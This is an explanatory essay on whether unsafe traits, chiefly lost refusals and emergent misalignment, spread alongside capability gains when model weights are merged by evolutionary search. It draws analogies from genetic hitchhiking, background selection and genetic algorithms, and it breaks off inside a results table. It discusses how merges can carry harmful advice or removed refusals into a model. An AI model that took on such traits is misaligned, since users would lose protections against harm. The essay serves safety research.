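# Do Unsafe Traits Hitchhike on Capability Gains in Evolutionary Model Merging?

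## Model merging and the traits at stake

Model merging makes a new AI model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing models, called donors. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its donors. In evolutionary model merging, a program tries many blends, scores each on a chosen task, and builds new blends from the best scorers.

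That score usually measures a skill, but a model has many other properties. For example, one donor might be a medical model that answers clinical questions well but has lost its refusals, so it complies with dangerous requests that a commercial chatbot would turn down. The other might be a general-purpose model that is weaker at medicine but refuses those requests. A search blends the two and keeps the merged model that answers medical questions best. The score does not directly reward preserving or removing the refusals, so the question is whether the merged model still has them.

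Donors like the medical one exist. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and found both less safe than Meta's general assistant built on the same base. They then blended each with the assistant in fixed proportions, without any search. The medical blend responded safely to 99.67% of a set of unsafe prompts and lost little medical skill. When they applied the recipe to a mathematics model from another family, its mathematical skill and safety both got worse. So blending can restore refusals, at least sometimes, when people choose the proportions with that goal in mind. A search that optimizes only for medical accuracy might settle on quite different proportions.

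### Fine-tuning, and why its products average well

Most models that people merge started as the same base model, a network that a developer trained at great expense on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection with one purpose, such as clinical questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter changes a base weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for that matrix (B has 32 columns, A has 32 rows) holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. BA has the same shape as W₀, so a developer can add it to the base weights once and get an ordinary model.

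It is not obvious that averaging two networks should give anything usable. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so two networks that started from different random weights will generally put the same function in different places, and their average mixes unrelated things. A shared base removes that problem. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuning tends to move the weights only a little, and each unit roughly keeps the role it had in the base. The fine-tuned models therefore tend to stay in one "basin", a region where the loss (the error that training reduces) is low throughout. For the midpoint of two models θ₁ and θ₂ they give a bound:

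L(midpoint) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is the loss and β is a constant that limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. The closer the two models are, the less the midpoint can fall short of the donors' average. This guarantee is weak for a property that the donors do not share. If one donor refuses dangerous requests and the other complies, a blend that refuses half of them is no worse than the donors' average.

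### Task vectors and the merge formula

The notation that merging research now uses comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, position by position, and the remainder is the task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. For a LoRA adapter it is just BA. A merge adds the task vectors of several donors to the base, each multiplied by its own merge coefficient λ:

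θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i

In a toy model with only two weights, suppose the base is (1.0, 2.0), the medical donor is (1.4, 1.8) and the safe donor is (1.1, 2.6). Subtracting the base from each donor gives the task vectors (0.4, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.6). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model is (1.25, 2.2). If a search changes the coefficients to 0.9 and 0.1 because this raises medical accuracy, the merged model becomes (1.37, 1.88), which is close to the medical donor. It then probably shares most of the medical donor's other behaviors too.

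A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including unwanted changes. Ilharco and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, barely changed. It was 16.4 for the original, 16.6 for the toxic model and 16.9 after the subtraction. Ranking the three models by perplexity alone would therefore place the toxic model just behind the original and ahead of the least toxic one.

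The choice of base matters especially for refusals, because it affects how a merge can lose them. Thakkar and colleagues used the raw pretrained model as their base and treated safety as something the assistant's task vector supplies. Such a merge can lose refusals simply because the search shrinks that vector's coefficient. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, started from assistants that had already been through safety training, so a donor's task vector can remove refusals only by damaging behavior the base already has.

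### What the standard rules do to a task vector

Ma and colleagues write the common merging rules as one formula, θ_base + Σ λ_i f(τ_i), where f depends on the rule. Plain task arithmetic leaves the vectors τ_i unchanged. Linear averaging also does, but its coefficients λ_i must sum to one, so the result is a weighted mean of the donors.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) merges two models at a time and usually works on their full weights, one layer at a time. To preserve the length of the weight vector, it moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. For example, halfway between two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the straight average has length 0.71 and the SLERP point has length 1.

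The TIES method, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), handles donors that change the same weight in opposite directions. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top fifth by default) and resetting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. In the two-weight example, the donors change the second weight by −0.2 and 0.6. Without the trimming step, TIES picks the positive sign and drops the medical donor's change of −0.2.

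DARE, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected effect on the network's internal signals the same. At p = 0.9, one change in ten remains, multiplied by ten. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often keep their skills after losing 90% of their changes this way, and sometimes 99%. DARE only prepares task vectors for merging, so practitioners follow it with task arithmetic or TIES.

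All these rules depend on the size, sign or direction of numbers, or on a random draw, and not on what a weight does. They therefore treat a change that weakens refusals the same way as one that improves diagnosis if the two are numerically similar.

### Three unsafe traits and their measures

An unsafe trait is a measurable harmful tendency of a model. Experiments on merging have measured three distinct unsafe traits, which arise differently and need different tests.

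The trait in the opening example is the loss of refusals. The model complies with harmful requests, often without anyone having intended it. Researchers measure this by sending the model a fixed list of unsafe prompts and having a classifier, itself a language model, label each response. The alignment score is the percentage of responses labeled safe, and the attack success rate is the percentage labeled unsafe. Thakkar and colleagues used 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails and the classifier Llama-Guard-3. Ma and colleagues used 400 requests from HarmBench and counted an attack as successful only when two classifiers both judged the response unsafe.

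The choice of classifier has a large effect on measured safety. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 responses by hand and found that HarmBench's own classifier agreed with their labels fairly well (κ = 0.78, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard agreed much less (κ = 0.42), and its attack success rates were 10 to 40 points higher. Safety figures from studies that use different classifiers are therefore hard to compare, though comparisons within one study are more reliable. A bad merge can also make a model look very safe because the model has lost its abilities and refuses everything, so Ma and colleagues report capability next to every safety number.

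Narrow harmful behaviour is harmful behaviour that someone trained into a model directly. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The medical adapters give bad medical advice, as they were trained to.

The same adapters also cause broad misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine or money, even though the training data contained no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One round of fine-tuning can therefore produce both narrow and broad harm, and merging may affect the two differently.

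To tell the narrow behaviour from the broad one, Zhou and Rodolà asked each model two matched sets of eight questions. In the general set, the user is bored, wants to make a quick buck, or has had enough of a spouse. The other set moves the same situations into the adapter's own field, so the bored user is in a hospital, or the user who wants a quick buck is a financial adviser. Harmful answers to the field questions measure the narrow behaviour, and harmful answers to the general questions measure the broad one. A medical set already existed, but Zhou and Rodolà had to write the financial one, and they regard the medical results as the primary evidence for readers who weigh the two differently.

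A language model judge scores every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below one threshold and its coherence score is above another, which excludes gibberish. A second judge from a different developer agreed with the first at κ = 0.79 on a blinded sample of 621 answers, and one human annotator agreed with the first judge at κ = 0.80 on 62 answers.

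Studies use different denominators for the misalignment rate. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) samples 50 answers to each question, 400 in all, and reports the proportion of all 400 that meet both thresholds. Zhou and Rodolà divide by the coherent answers only. If 100 of 400 answers are incoherent and 60 of the rest are misaligned, the rate is 15% by the first method and 20% by the second. The gap widens when a merge makes more answers incoherent.

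For merges, retention is often the more useful figure. It is the strength of a trait in the merged model as a share of its strength in the donor. Zhou and Rodolà subtract the unmodified base model's level from both. If the base never gives misaligned answers, the donor gives them 40% of the time, and the merged model gives them 10% of the time, retention is 25%. They compute retention for both narrow and broad harm, which puts the two on the same scale.

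### What the hypothesis needs

Geneticists use the word hitchhiking for the spread of a gene variant that does nothing for its bearer but is inherited together with one that does. The hypothesis about merging is that an unsafe trait can spread in the same way, alongside a skill that the search rewards. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. **A donor carries both the skill and the trait.** The medical model of Thakkar and colleagues meets this condition. If the best medical donor also refuses dangerous requests, there is nothing unsafe to carry along.
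2. **The skill and the trait are hard to separate in the weights.** Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image-recognition tasks are close to perpendicular, which helps to explain why two of them can be added with little loss. That finding concerns vectors from different donors. A skill and a trait from one donor arrive in a single vector, and a single λ scales both. A search with a separate coefficient for each block of layers might pull them apart, if they sit in different blocks.
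3. **The search favours the skill enough to favour the donor.** The medical donor has to keep a large share in the winning blends. The safe donor may help as well, for instance by following the format of the questions better, and then its refusals could be what comes along.
4. **Fitness does not register the trait.** Fitness is the score by which the search ranks candidate merges. A multiple-choice medical exam contains no dangerous requests, so lost refusals cost nothing on it. Narrow harm is a less clear case: a donor trained to give bad medical advice may well do worse on a medical exam, and the search would then select against it. The same donor trained on bad financial advice could pass unnoticed.

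## Hitchhiking, linkage and background selection in genetics

Geneticists worked out similar conditions decades ago for genes on the same chromosome. A chromosome is a long DNA molecule, and parents pass on large stretches of it intact. A site on it can come in several versions, called variants or alleles, and a variant's frequency is the share of chromosomes in the population that carry it. Hitchhiking happens because variants on the same stretch are inherited together.

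Recombination limits hitchhiking. When an animal or plant makes eggs or sperm, its two copies of each chromosome exchange segments, which can place a variant next to different variants. The recombination rate between two sites, written c, is the chance per generation that variants at those sites are separated. It is near 0 for sites that are almost always inherited together and 0.5 for sites on different chromosomes.

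### Linkage disequilibrium

Take a variant A at one site and a variant B at another, with frequencies p_A and p_B, and let p_AB be the share of chromosomes that carry both. If the two were independent, p_AB would equal p_A times p_B. Linkage disequilibrium is the difference:

D = p_AB − p_A·p_B

If A and B each occur on 10% of chromosomes, and always on the same ones, then D = 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. D is positive when A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they occur together less often.

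Recombination wears D down. In each generation a fraction c of the chromosomes have just been put together from two different parental copies, and if mating is random, the variants at the two sites are then independent draws. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − c, keeps the old association, so after t generations

D_t = (1 − c)^t · D_0

At c = 0.5 the association halves every generation. At c = 0.01 it takes 69 generations to halve, and at c = 0.001 about 690.

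Two sites are linked when c is low, which depends on where they lie. They are in linkage disequilibrium when D is nonzero, which depends on the population at that moment, so even sites on different chromosomes can be in linkage disequilibrium. For example, in a population founded with equal numbers from two pure strains, D starts at its largest possible size, 0.25, for every pair of sites where the strains differ. A merge of two donors starts from a similar position.

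### Selection as a covariance

To see what D does under selection, it helps to have a general rule for how selection changes the average of any trait. George Price published one in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Let w be an individual's fitness, here its number of offspring, and z the value of some trait. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, each parent's z counts w times in the next generation, and the new mean is the average of w·z divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old mean gives

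change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Suppose two of four individuals carry a variant and leave 3 and 2 offspring, while the other two leave 2 and 1. Mean fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and carrying the variant is 0.25, so the carriers' share rises by 0.25/2 = 0.125, from half of the parents to five of the eight offspring. Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring, which recombination and mutation can produce.

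The covariance term does not depend on why the trait and fitness are correlated. Suppose that chromosomes with B leave 1 + s offspring for every one left by chromosomes without it, and that A has no effect. The covariance between fitness and carrying A is then s·D, so A's frequency changes by s·D / (mean fitness) in one generation, solely because of its association with B. *The effect of linkage on limits to artificial selection* (Hill and Robertson, 1966) has the same term in its equation for a variant's expected change, next to a separate term for the variant's own effect.

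That is the whole theory of hitchhiking for a single generation. Over many generations, the effect depends on how fast selection spreads B relative to how fast recombination destroys D.

### How much of its neighbourhood a favoured variant keeps

Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces the term "hitchhiking" to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer about two linked variants that were both under selection. Later work builds on the standard model that Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) introduced in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. They wanted to know why species with enormous populations do not carry much more genetic variation than species with small ones, and suspected that favoured variants sweep away the variation around them as they spread.

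In the hitchhiking model, a favoured mutation B appears once, on a single chromosome. That chromosome happens to carry a at a neighbouring site, where other chromosomes carry either a or A, and which one they carry doesn't affect fitness. B then spreads until every chromosome has it. The question is how many copies of B are still linked to the a that B started with.

The easiest way to find out is to follow one of the winning copies backwards in time, as LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection*, a textbook chapter, does. In any generation, recombination strikes between the two sites with probability c. It matters only if the other chromosome in the exchange lacks B, because a partner that has B will usually have the same neighbour too. If B's frequency at that time is p, the chance of a swap that matters is c(1 − p). The chance that no such swap ever happened is then about

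exp(−c · Σ(1 − p))

where the sum runs over all the generations of the spread. A variant with a constant advantage s spreads along an S-shaped curve, and for that curve the sum comes to ln(1/p0)/s, where p0 is the starting frequency. Putting this in gives

share of winning copies that keep the original neighbour ≈ p0^(c/s)

The exponent is the recombination rate divided by the advantage. The values in the table are for an advantage of 5% and a mutation that starts on one chromosome in 10,000. The last column gives the final frequency of a neighbouring variant that 5% of the population carried beforehand.

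| Recombination rate c | c/s | Copies that keep the original neighbour | Neighbour's frequency, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 83% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1 | about 0.01% | 5% |

A fifty-fold increase in c takes the neighbour from near-certain success to no gain. Charlesworth likewise summarises the theory as requiring c/s to be well below 1 for hitchhiking to have much effect. The strength of selection matters because recombination can separate B from its neighbour only while the population contains chromosomes both with and without B, and a strong advantage shortens that period.

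Maynard Smith and Haigh used a simpler approximation, in which the share of copies that lose the original neighbour is (c/s)·ln(1/p0). It works for small losses but overestimates large ones. With c/s = 0.05 and a starting frequency of one in a million, it gives a loss of 69%, while their exact calculation gives 49.8% and the power formula gives 49.9%.

Barton (1998), in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies*, refined the result in two ways. He counted neighbours that leave B's background and later return to it, which raises the figure at c/s = 0.2 by about 7%, from 16% to 17%. He also accounted for luck in the early generations, which matters more. Most new favoured mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, and the few that survive tend to be those that spread quickly at first. In their early generations, the survivors are on average 1/(2s) times as common as the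 simple curve predicts, or ten times as common for s = 0.05. That is roughly like starting the sweep at a frequency of one in 1,000, and it would raise the 16% to about 25%.

The effect of a sweep depends on how B spreads as well as on its final advantage. Maynard Smith and Haigh compared a mutation that helps its bearer in a single copy with a recessive one, which helps only when an individual has two copies. They gave both an advantage of 10% and a starting frequency of one in a million, and asked how close a site must be for the sweep to cut the competing variant A to a tenth of its former frequency. In the first case c can be as high as 0.00036. In the recessive case it has to be below about 0.00000001, because selection barely favours a recessive variant while it is rare. The variant therefore stays at low frequency for longer, which gives recombination more time to separate it from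 the variants linked to it.

The affected stretch of a real chromosome is usually short. According to LibreTexts, at a typical recombination rate, the sweep of a mutation with a 0.1% advantage reduces variation over tens of thousands of DNA letters, and a 1% advantage extends this to about a hundred thousand. Human chromosomes are tens to hundreds of millions of letters long. Without recombination, there is no such limit. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* notes that a single sweep in bacteria can remove the variation on a whole chromosome.

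Researchers have observed hitchhiking in HIV as it happened. LibreTexts reproduces sequences that Williams and Pennings published in 2019, from a patient taking the drug efavirenz. The patient's viruses were genetically varied at the start of treatment. In a sample taken 161 days later, the viruses had a new mutation that made them resistant to the drug, and nearly all had the same variants at the surrounding sites. The drug selected for the resistance mutation, and the rest of the sequence in which it arose spread with it. The data do not show whether any of the accompanying variants harmed the virus.

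### Harmful hitchhikers

A passenger that lowers fitness can still spread. Let B add s to fitness, let the harmful variant d subtract k, and suppose that the effects simply add up. The change in d's frequency p_d in one generation is then about

s·D − k·p_d(1 − p_d)

where D now measures the association between B and d. The first part is the lift from B and the second is d's own cost. While every chromosome with B also has d and no other chromosome does, D equals p_d(1 − p_d), and the total is (s − k)·p_d(1 − p_d). In this simplest case a harmful variant rises as long as its cost is smaller than the benefit it travels with. For s = 0.05 and k = 0.02, the pair spreads like a single variant with an advantage of 0.03.

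The condition becomes harder to meet as recombination reduces D. With those numbers, d declines once D drops below 40% of p_d(1 − p_d). By then some chromosomes carry B without d, and these have the full advantage of 0.05 and will eventually displace those that carry both. Whether the harm lasts therefore depends on whether a chromosome with B but not d appears, and survives its first risky generations, before the last copy of the harmless allele is lost.

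Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated the probability that a sweep permanently removes the harmless version of a linked site that is itself under weak selection. This probability is very roughly exp(−N·c), where N is the population size and c is the recombination rate between the two sites. The formula doesn't include s, the advantage of the sweeping mutation, because two effects roughly cancel. A larger s makes the sweep faster, which gives recombination less time to put the beneficial mutation and the harmless version on the same chromosome, but such a chromosome is more likely to spread if it does appear.

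Simulations of 200 chromosomes tested the formula. At c = 0.01 and an advantage of 10%, B took over in 17 runs, and the alternative variant at the linked site vanished in 7 of them, compared with a predicted 7.45. At c = 0.05 it vanished in none of 13. So a harmful linked variant can become fixed in a small population, whereas in a population of a million a harmless version can survive a sweep even when it is in the same gene as the favoured mutation. The small-population result is the relevant one for a search that keeps a few dozen candidates.

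All of this assumes that d reduces its bearers' fitness where selection takes place, but some harm does not appear there. The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, adapted to soil contaminated by copper mines, and the adapted plants carry a variant that kills their offspring when they cross with certain plants from elsewhere. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* attributes the variant's spread to a neighbouring site that selection favoured on the mine. Mining there began in the 1860s, so this took about 150 generations at most. Nobody has found the lethal variant in neighbouring populations off the mine.

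The study's simulations treat the lethal variant as neutral and start it at a frequency of 5%. Linked variants within c = 0.005 of the favoured site then often reach high frequency. This also happens, though less reliably, when the favoured variant was already present in 5% or 10% of the population before selection began. On the mine, where plants mostly cross with each other, the lethality barely reduces fitness because it appears only in a cross that rarely happens there, much as lost refusals do not appear in a medical exam.

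### Linkage and pleiotropy

Two traits can also spread together because a single variant causes both, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant of the haemoglobin gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Recombination cannot separate the protection from the disease because the same variant causes both. The variant also has ordinary hitchhikers. Charlesworth cites work from 1978 that found other DNA differences near the haemoglobin gene associated with it, and recombination can separate these from the variant because they are at different sites.

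Pleiotropy and linkage look the same in a single generation, because both produce a covariance between fitness and the trait, and Price's formula predicts the same change for both. Recombination multiplies D between two linked sites by 1 − c each generation, but it cannot separate the effects of a single pleiotropic variant. A breeder can therefore test for linkage by crossing carriers with non-carriers and looking for offspring that have one trait without the other.

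One recombinant offspring shows that the traits are separable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they are not. At a recombination rate of c = 0.001, a breeder has to examine about 3,000 offspring to have a 95% chance of seeing a recombinant. A breeder who stopped after a few hundred would probably conclude that one gene controls both traits. In the monkeyflower, copper tolerance and hybrid lethality are so closely linked that it was natural to suspect a single gene, and it took fine genetic mapping to show that the two traits have separate genes.

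Linkage and pleiotropy also have different remedies. When a harmful allele is merely linked to a beneficial one, more recombination helps, and so does selection against the harm, which favors recombinants that carry only the beneficial allele. Under pleiotropy, where one variant causes both effects, selection on both traits can only reach a compromise unless another variant provides the benefit without the harm. Several different mutations may well do so, and which of them a population ends up with depends on which were available when selection began.

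### Background selection

In background selection, the reverse of hitchhiking, selection removes a variant because it is near a harmful mutation. Harmful mutations arise all the time, and when selection removes one, it also removes the other variants on the same chromosome, including harmless or useful ones. *The Effect of Deleterious Mutations on Neutral Molecular Variation* (Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth, 1993) named this process and calculated how much variation it removes.

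They begin with a stretch of DNA that does not recombine. Let U be the number of new harmful mutations that an individual acquires in that stretch per generation, counting both copies, and let sh be the fitness cost of carrying a single copy of one. (Here s is the cost of two copies and h is the proportion of it that a single copy causes.) New mutations come in as selection removes old ones, and the number per chromosome settles into a Poisson distribution with mean U/2sh. The share of chromosomes that have none at all is therefore

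exp(−U/2sh)

Without recombination, only these chromosomes leave descendants in the long term, because a neutral variant on any other chromosome is tied to a mutation that selection will eventually remove. The population therefore maintains only as much neutral variation as one made up of these chromosomes alone, so the same expression gives the fraction of neutral variation that remains.

With sh = 0.02, a typical estimate for fruit flies, a harmful mutation persists for about 50 generations. If U is 0.01, 78% of the variation remains. If U is 0.1, the average chromosome has 2.5 harmful mutations and 8% of the variation remains.

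Charlesworth and colleagues tested the formula by simulating populations of various sizes, with about a thousand sites exposed to harmful mutation. In a population of 3,200 with the lower mutation rate, 73% of the variation remained, compared with the 78% given by the formula, a difference within the margin of error. In a population of 1,600 with the higher mutation rate, 12% remained, compared with 8% from the formula.

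The formula failed when selection was very weak. With a fitness reduction of only 0.002 and U = 0.01, it again predicts that 8% of neutral diversity will remain, but 98% remained in a simulated population of 1,600. Selection that weak removes lightly burdened chromosomes so slowly that neutral variants on them can first become common by chance. In a population of 6,400, the figure dropped to 18%, much closer to the prediction. Recombination also quickly weakened the effect, which was undetectable at a recombination rate of 0.001 between adjacent sites.

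Background selection and hitchhiking are hard to tell apart in real genomes because both remove variation where recombination is rare. LibreTexts fits a model of each to the same fruit-fly data, and the two curves nearly coincide. Individual regions can help distinguish them. Charlesworth and colleagues predict that background selection removes 22% of the variation on the fly's small fourth chromosome, which does not recombine. The one gene that researchers had sequenced there showed no variation, so background selection cannot be the only cause. Another may be a recent sweep.

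Background selection reduces neutral variation and also affects variants under weak selection. In *Effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants*, Charlesworth found that it makes slightly harmful mutations more likely to take over a population and advantageous ones less likely. When most chromosomes carry harmful mutations that will eventually eliminate them, a variant's survival depends more on chance and less on small differences in fitness.

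### Selection interference

Favoured variants can also interfere with one another. Suppose A and B are both beneficial but arise on different copies of the same chromosome. Without recombination, no copy can have both, so the copies compete and one of the improvements is lost. Hill and Robertson studied this problem with animal breeding in mind, where a breeder keeps the best few animals in each generation. They wanted to know how much linkage reduces the improvement a breeder can eventually achieve.

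They could not find a general solution to their equations, so they ran simulations, usually 400 for each combination of settings. In one set, the breeder measures 40 animals and keeps the best 20, and each of two equally useful variants starts at a frequency of 10%. When the two are unlinked, each has an 80% chance of eventually taking over. The chance falls to 70% at c = 0.025 and to 61% with no recombination. In the worst case they simulated, complete linkage reduced the total improvement by about 30%.

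Linkage never significantly helped. For each of 210 combinations of settings, they calculated D from the types of chromosome that had won in the repeated runs. D was negative in 130 cases, zero in 72 and positive in only 8, and none of those 8 values differed significantly from zero. A negative D means that the runs ended with one good variant and one bad one more often than they would have if the two outcomes were independent.

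This puzzled them at first, because the populations started with D = 0, and in a very large population with multiplicative fitness effects D would have stayed there. Their explanation was that when B is rare and strongly favoured, only a few chromosomes carry it at the start, and nearly the whole population will descend from those few. If none of them happens to carry A, only recombination can bring the two together. While B is sweeping, selection on A therefore takes place in what is effectively a tiny population.

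This account fits two other results. First, a linked variant had no detectable influence on its neighbour until its own effect was more than half as large as the neighbour's, so variants with larger effects interfere with those with smaller effects, and seldom the reverse. Second, tightly linked and unlinked populations usually improved at nearly the same pace for roughly the first N/2 generations, where N is the number of breeding animals. After that, the linked populations levelled off sooner, so a breeder who judged by early progress would have missed the problem.

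Hill and Robertson also considered what a breeder could do about it, such as adding a generation of free mating between rounds of selection. This roughly doubles the recombination per round, but in their model it never raised the final gain by more than about 6%. More recombination helps only if the better combination has not already been lost from the population.

### Hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

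A genetic algorithm is a search program built on the same principles. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones more often, and makes new candidates by recombining and mutating the copies. Its appeal rests on the idea that recombination can combine good parts of different candidates. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a problem designed so that this should work perfectly.

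Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the maximum score is 64. The blocks do not affect one another, and any two strings with different completed blocks look like ideal parents. The algorithm started with 128 random strings. For most pairs of parents, it cut both strings at one random point and swapped the ends. It then flipped each bit with probability 0.005.

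*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994), by the same three researchers, compared the genetic algorithm with several hill-climbers, which work on one string at a time. The simplest starts with a random string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps each change unless the score drops. Across 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the perfect string, about ten times as many as the simple hill-climber's 6,179, even though the problem was designed to suit the genetic algorithm. Two other hill-climbers, which moved only when the score improved, had not found the string after 256,000 evaluations.

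Hitchhiking explains much of the gap. When a string completes a block, it scores higher than most of the population, and its copies spread along with everything else on the string, including the zeros in its unfinished blocks. Those zeros don't lower the score, because a block with seven correct bits scores the same as one with none. As the copies take over, strings with a 1 in those positions disappear, along with their partial progress on other blocks. If every string has a 0 at some position, recombination can no longer supply a 1 there, and only a mutation can. The simple hill-climber avoids this problem because it has no population, and it keeps a finished block while changing bits elsewhere.

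Mitchell and her colleagues noticed that hitchhiking was strongest at positions close to the successful block, as the genetic theory predicts. The formula from the 1974 model gives a rough estimate of its size. Their algorithm recombined 70% of pairs, so two bits eight places apart were separated with a probability of about 0.09 per generation. It also limited even the best string to an expected 1.5 offspring. If a string grew at that rate from a single copy among 128, about a third of its descendants would still have the original bit eight places away. (The growth is so fast that the formula needs ln(1 + s) in place of s.) With a limit of three offspring, the fraction would be about two thirds. The real runs were messier, but the estimate shows why limiting offspring reduces hitchhiking.

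Increasing the reward for partial solutions can make hitchhiking worse. In 1993, Forrest and Mitchell tried a second version of the problem that gave extra points for certain combinations of finished blocks. They expected the bonus to help, but the genetic algorithm took longer, averaging about 74,000 evaluations against about 62,000 without the bonus in the same set of experiments. A string that had earned a bonus outscored its rivals by more, so its copies spread through the population faster and carried its useless bits with them.

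To measure how much hitchhiking had slowed the real genetic algorithm, the 1994 paper describes an idealized one without hitchhiking. This algorithm draws fresh random strings, stores each completed block when it first appears, and immediately combines the stored blocks. A given block is complete in one random string out of 256, and finding all eight takes 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 696 evaluations. This is nearly nine times faster than the hill-climber and almost ninety times faster than the real algorithm. The method is impractical because it requires knowing in advance what a good block looks like.

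A real algorithm can get closer to the ideal. A larger population, a higher mutation rate and weaker selection help keep both values available at every position, and more frequent recombination separates good blocks from hitchhiking bits sooner. But these measures work against each other. Selection must be strong enough to keep a finished block, and a mutation rate high enough to restore lost bits will also break finished blocks.

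## How an evolutionary merge search selects and recombines weights

An evolutionary merge search resembles a genetic algorithm, but its candidates are merge recipes instead of strings of bits. Each recipe is a short list of numbers, mostly merge coefficients. The search measures a recipe's fitness by building the merged model and running it on a set of problems. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced the method for large language models in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese.

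The three donor models were all built from the same base, Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Shisa Gamma was fluent in Japanese but weak at mathematics, while WizardMath and Abel were good at mathematics but poor at Japanese.

### One generation of CMA-ES

The search algorithm was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). From one generation to the next, it keeps a description of where good candidates probably lie rather than the candidates themselves. This description consists of a centre m, a step size σ, and a covariance matrix C that records which numbers in the recipe tend to rise and fall together.

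At the start of each generation, the program draws candidates from a bell curve around the centre, m. Each candidate is m + σ·L·z, where z is a list of independent random numbers and L is a matrix square root of C. Akiba and colleagues started every number in the recipe at 0.5 with σ = 1/6, so about 95% of the first draws lay between 0.17 and 0.83. They drew 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ candidates per generation, where n is the length of the recipe and the brackets mean rounding down.

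The reported merge used DARE with TIES and had two numbers per donor, the merge coefficient and the density, which is the share of the task vector's entries that the merge keeps. With three donors, there are six numbers, which gives nine candidates per generation.

The program then builds and scores the nine merged models. Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 school-level word problems in Japanese, and an answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The problems were translated from the test set of GSM8K, a standard English collection. Akiba and colleagues avoided the training set because open mathematics models had already trained on it, and they set aside another 250 test problems for the final evaluation.

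After scoring, the program ranks the candidates and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. Hansen (2016) calls this step "moving the mean" in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. With nine candidates and standard settings, the best four get weights of about 0.49, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.07, and the other five do not affect the new centre.

Lastly, the program updates σ and C. The step size grows if the centre has been moving steadily in one direction and shrinks if its recent moves have cancelled out. For the matrix, *EvoGrad* (2025), a paper on search algorithms, gives an update of this form:

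new C = (1 − c₁ − c_μ)·C + c₁·p pᵀ + c_μ·Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

Here p summarises the centre's recent moves, yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, wᵢ is that candidate's weight, and c₁ and c_μ are small constants. If the best candidates have high coefficients for both Abel and Shisa Gamma, the matrix records the association, and the next draws will more often have both high or both low.

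Akiba and colleagues tried 1,000 merges in this way, over about 111 generations, and kept the one with the highest fitness. Scoring the merges required more than a million answers.

### Searching over layers, and the Japanese mathematics result

The search just described blends weights, so it works in what Akiba and colleagues call parameter space. They also searched in data-flow space, where every layer keeps its original weights and the search selects which layers the text passes through. They laid the layers of two donors, 64 in total, end to end, repeated the sequence three times, and gave each of the 192 slots a switch that includes or skips its layer.

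A layer in such a model may receive signals from a layer it never trained with, so the search also sets a scaling factor for each jump. Removing these factors from a finished model reduced its performance by more than 20 percent. The approach can also be combined with blending, by first searching for a good blend and then interleaving its layers with a donor model's.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
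|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
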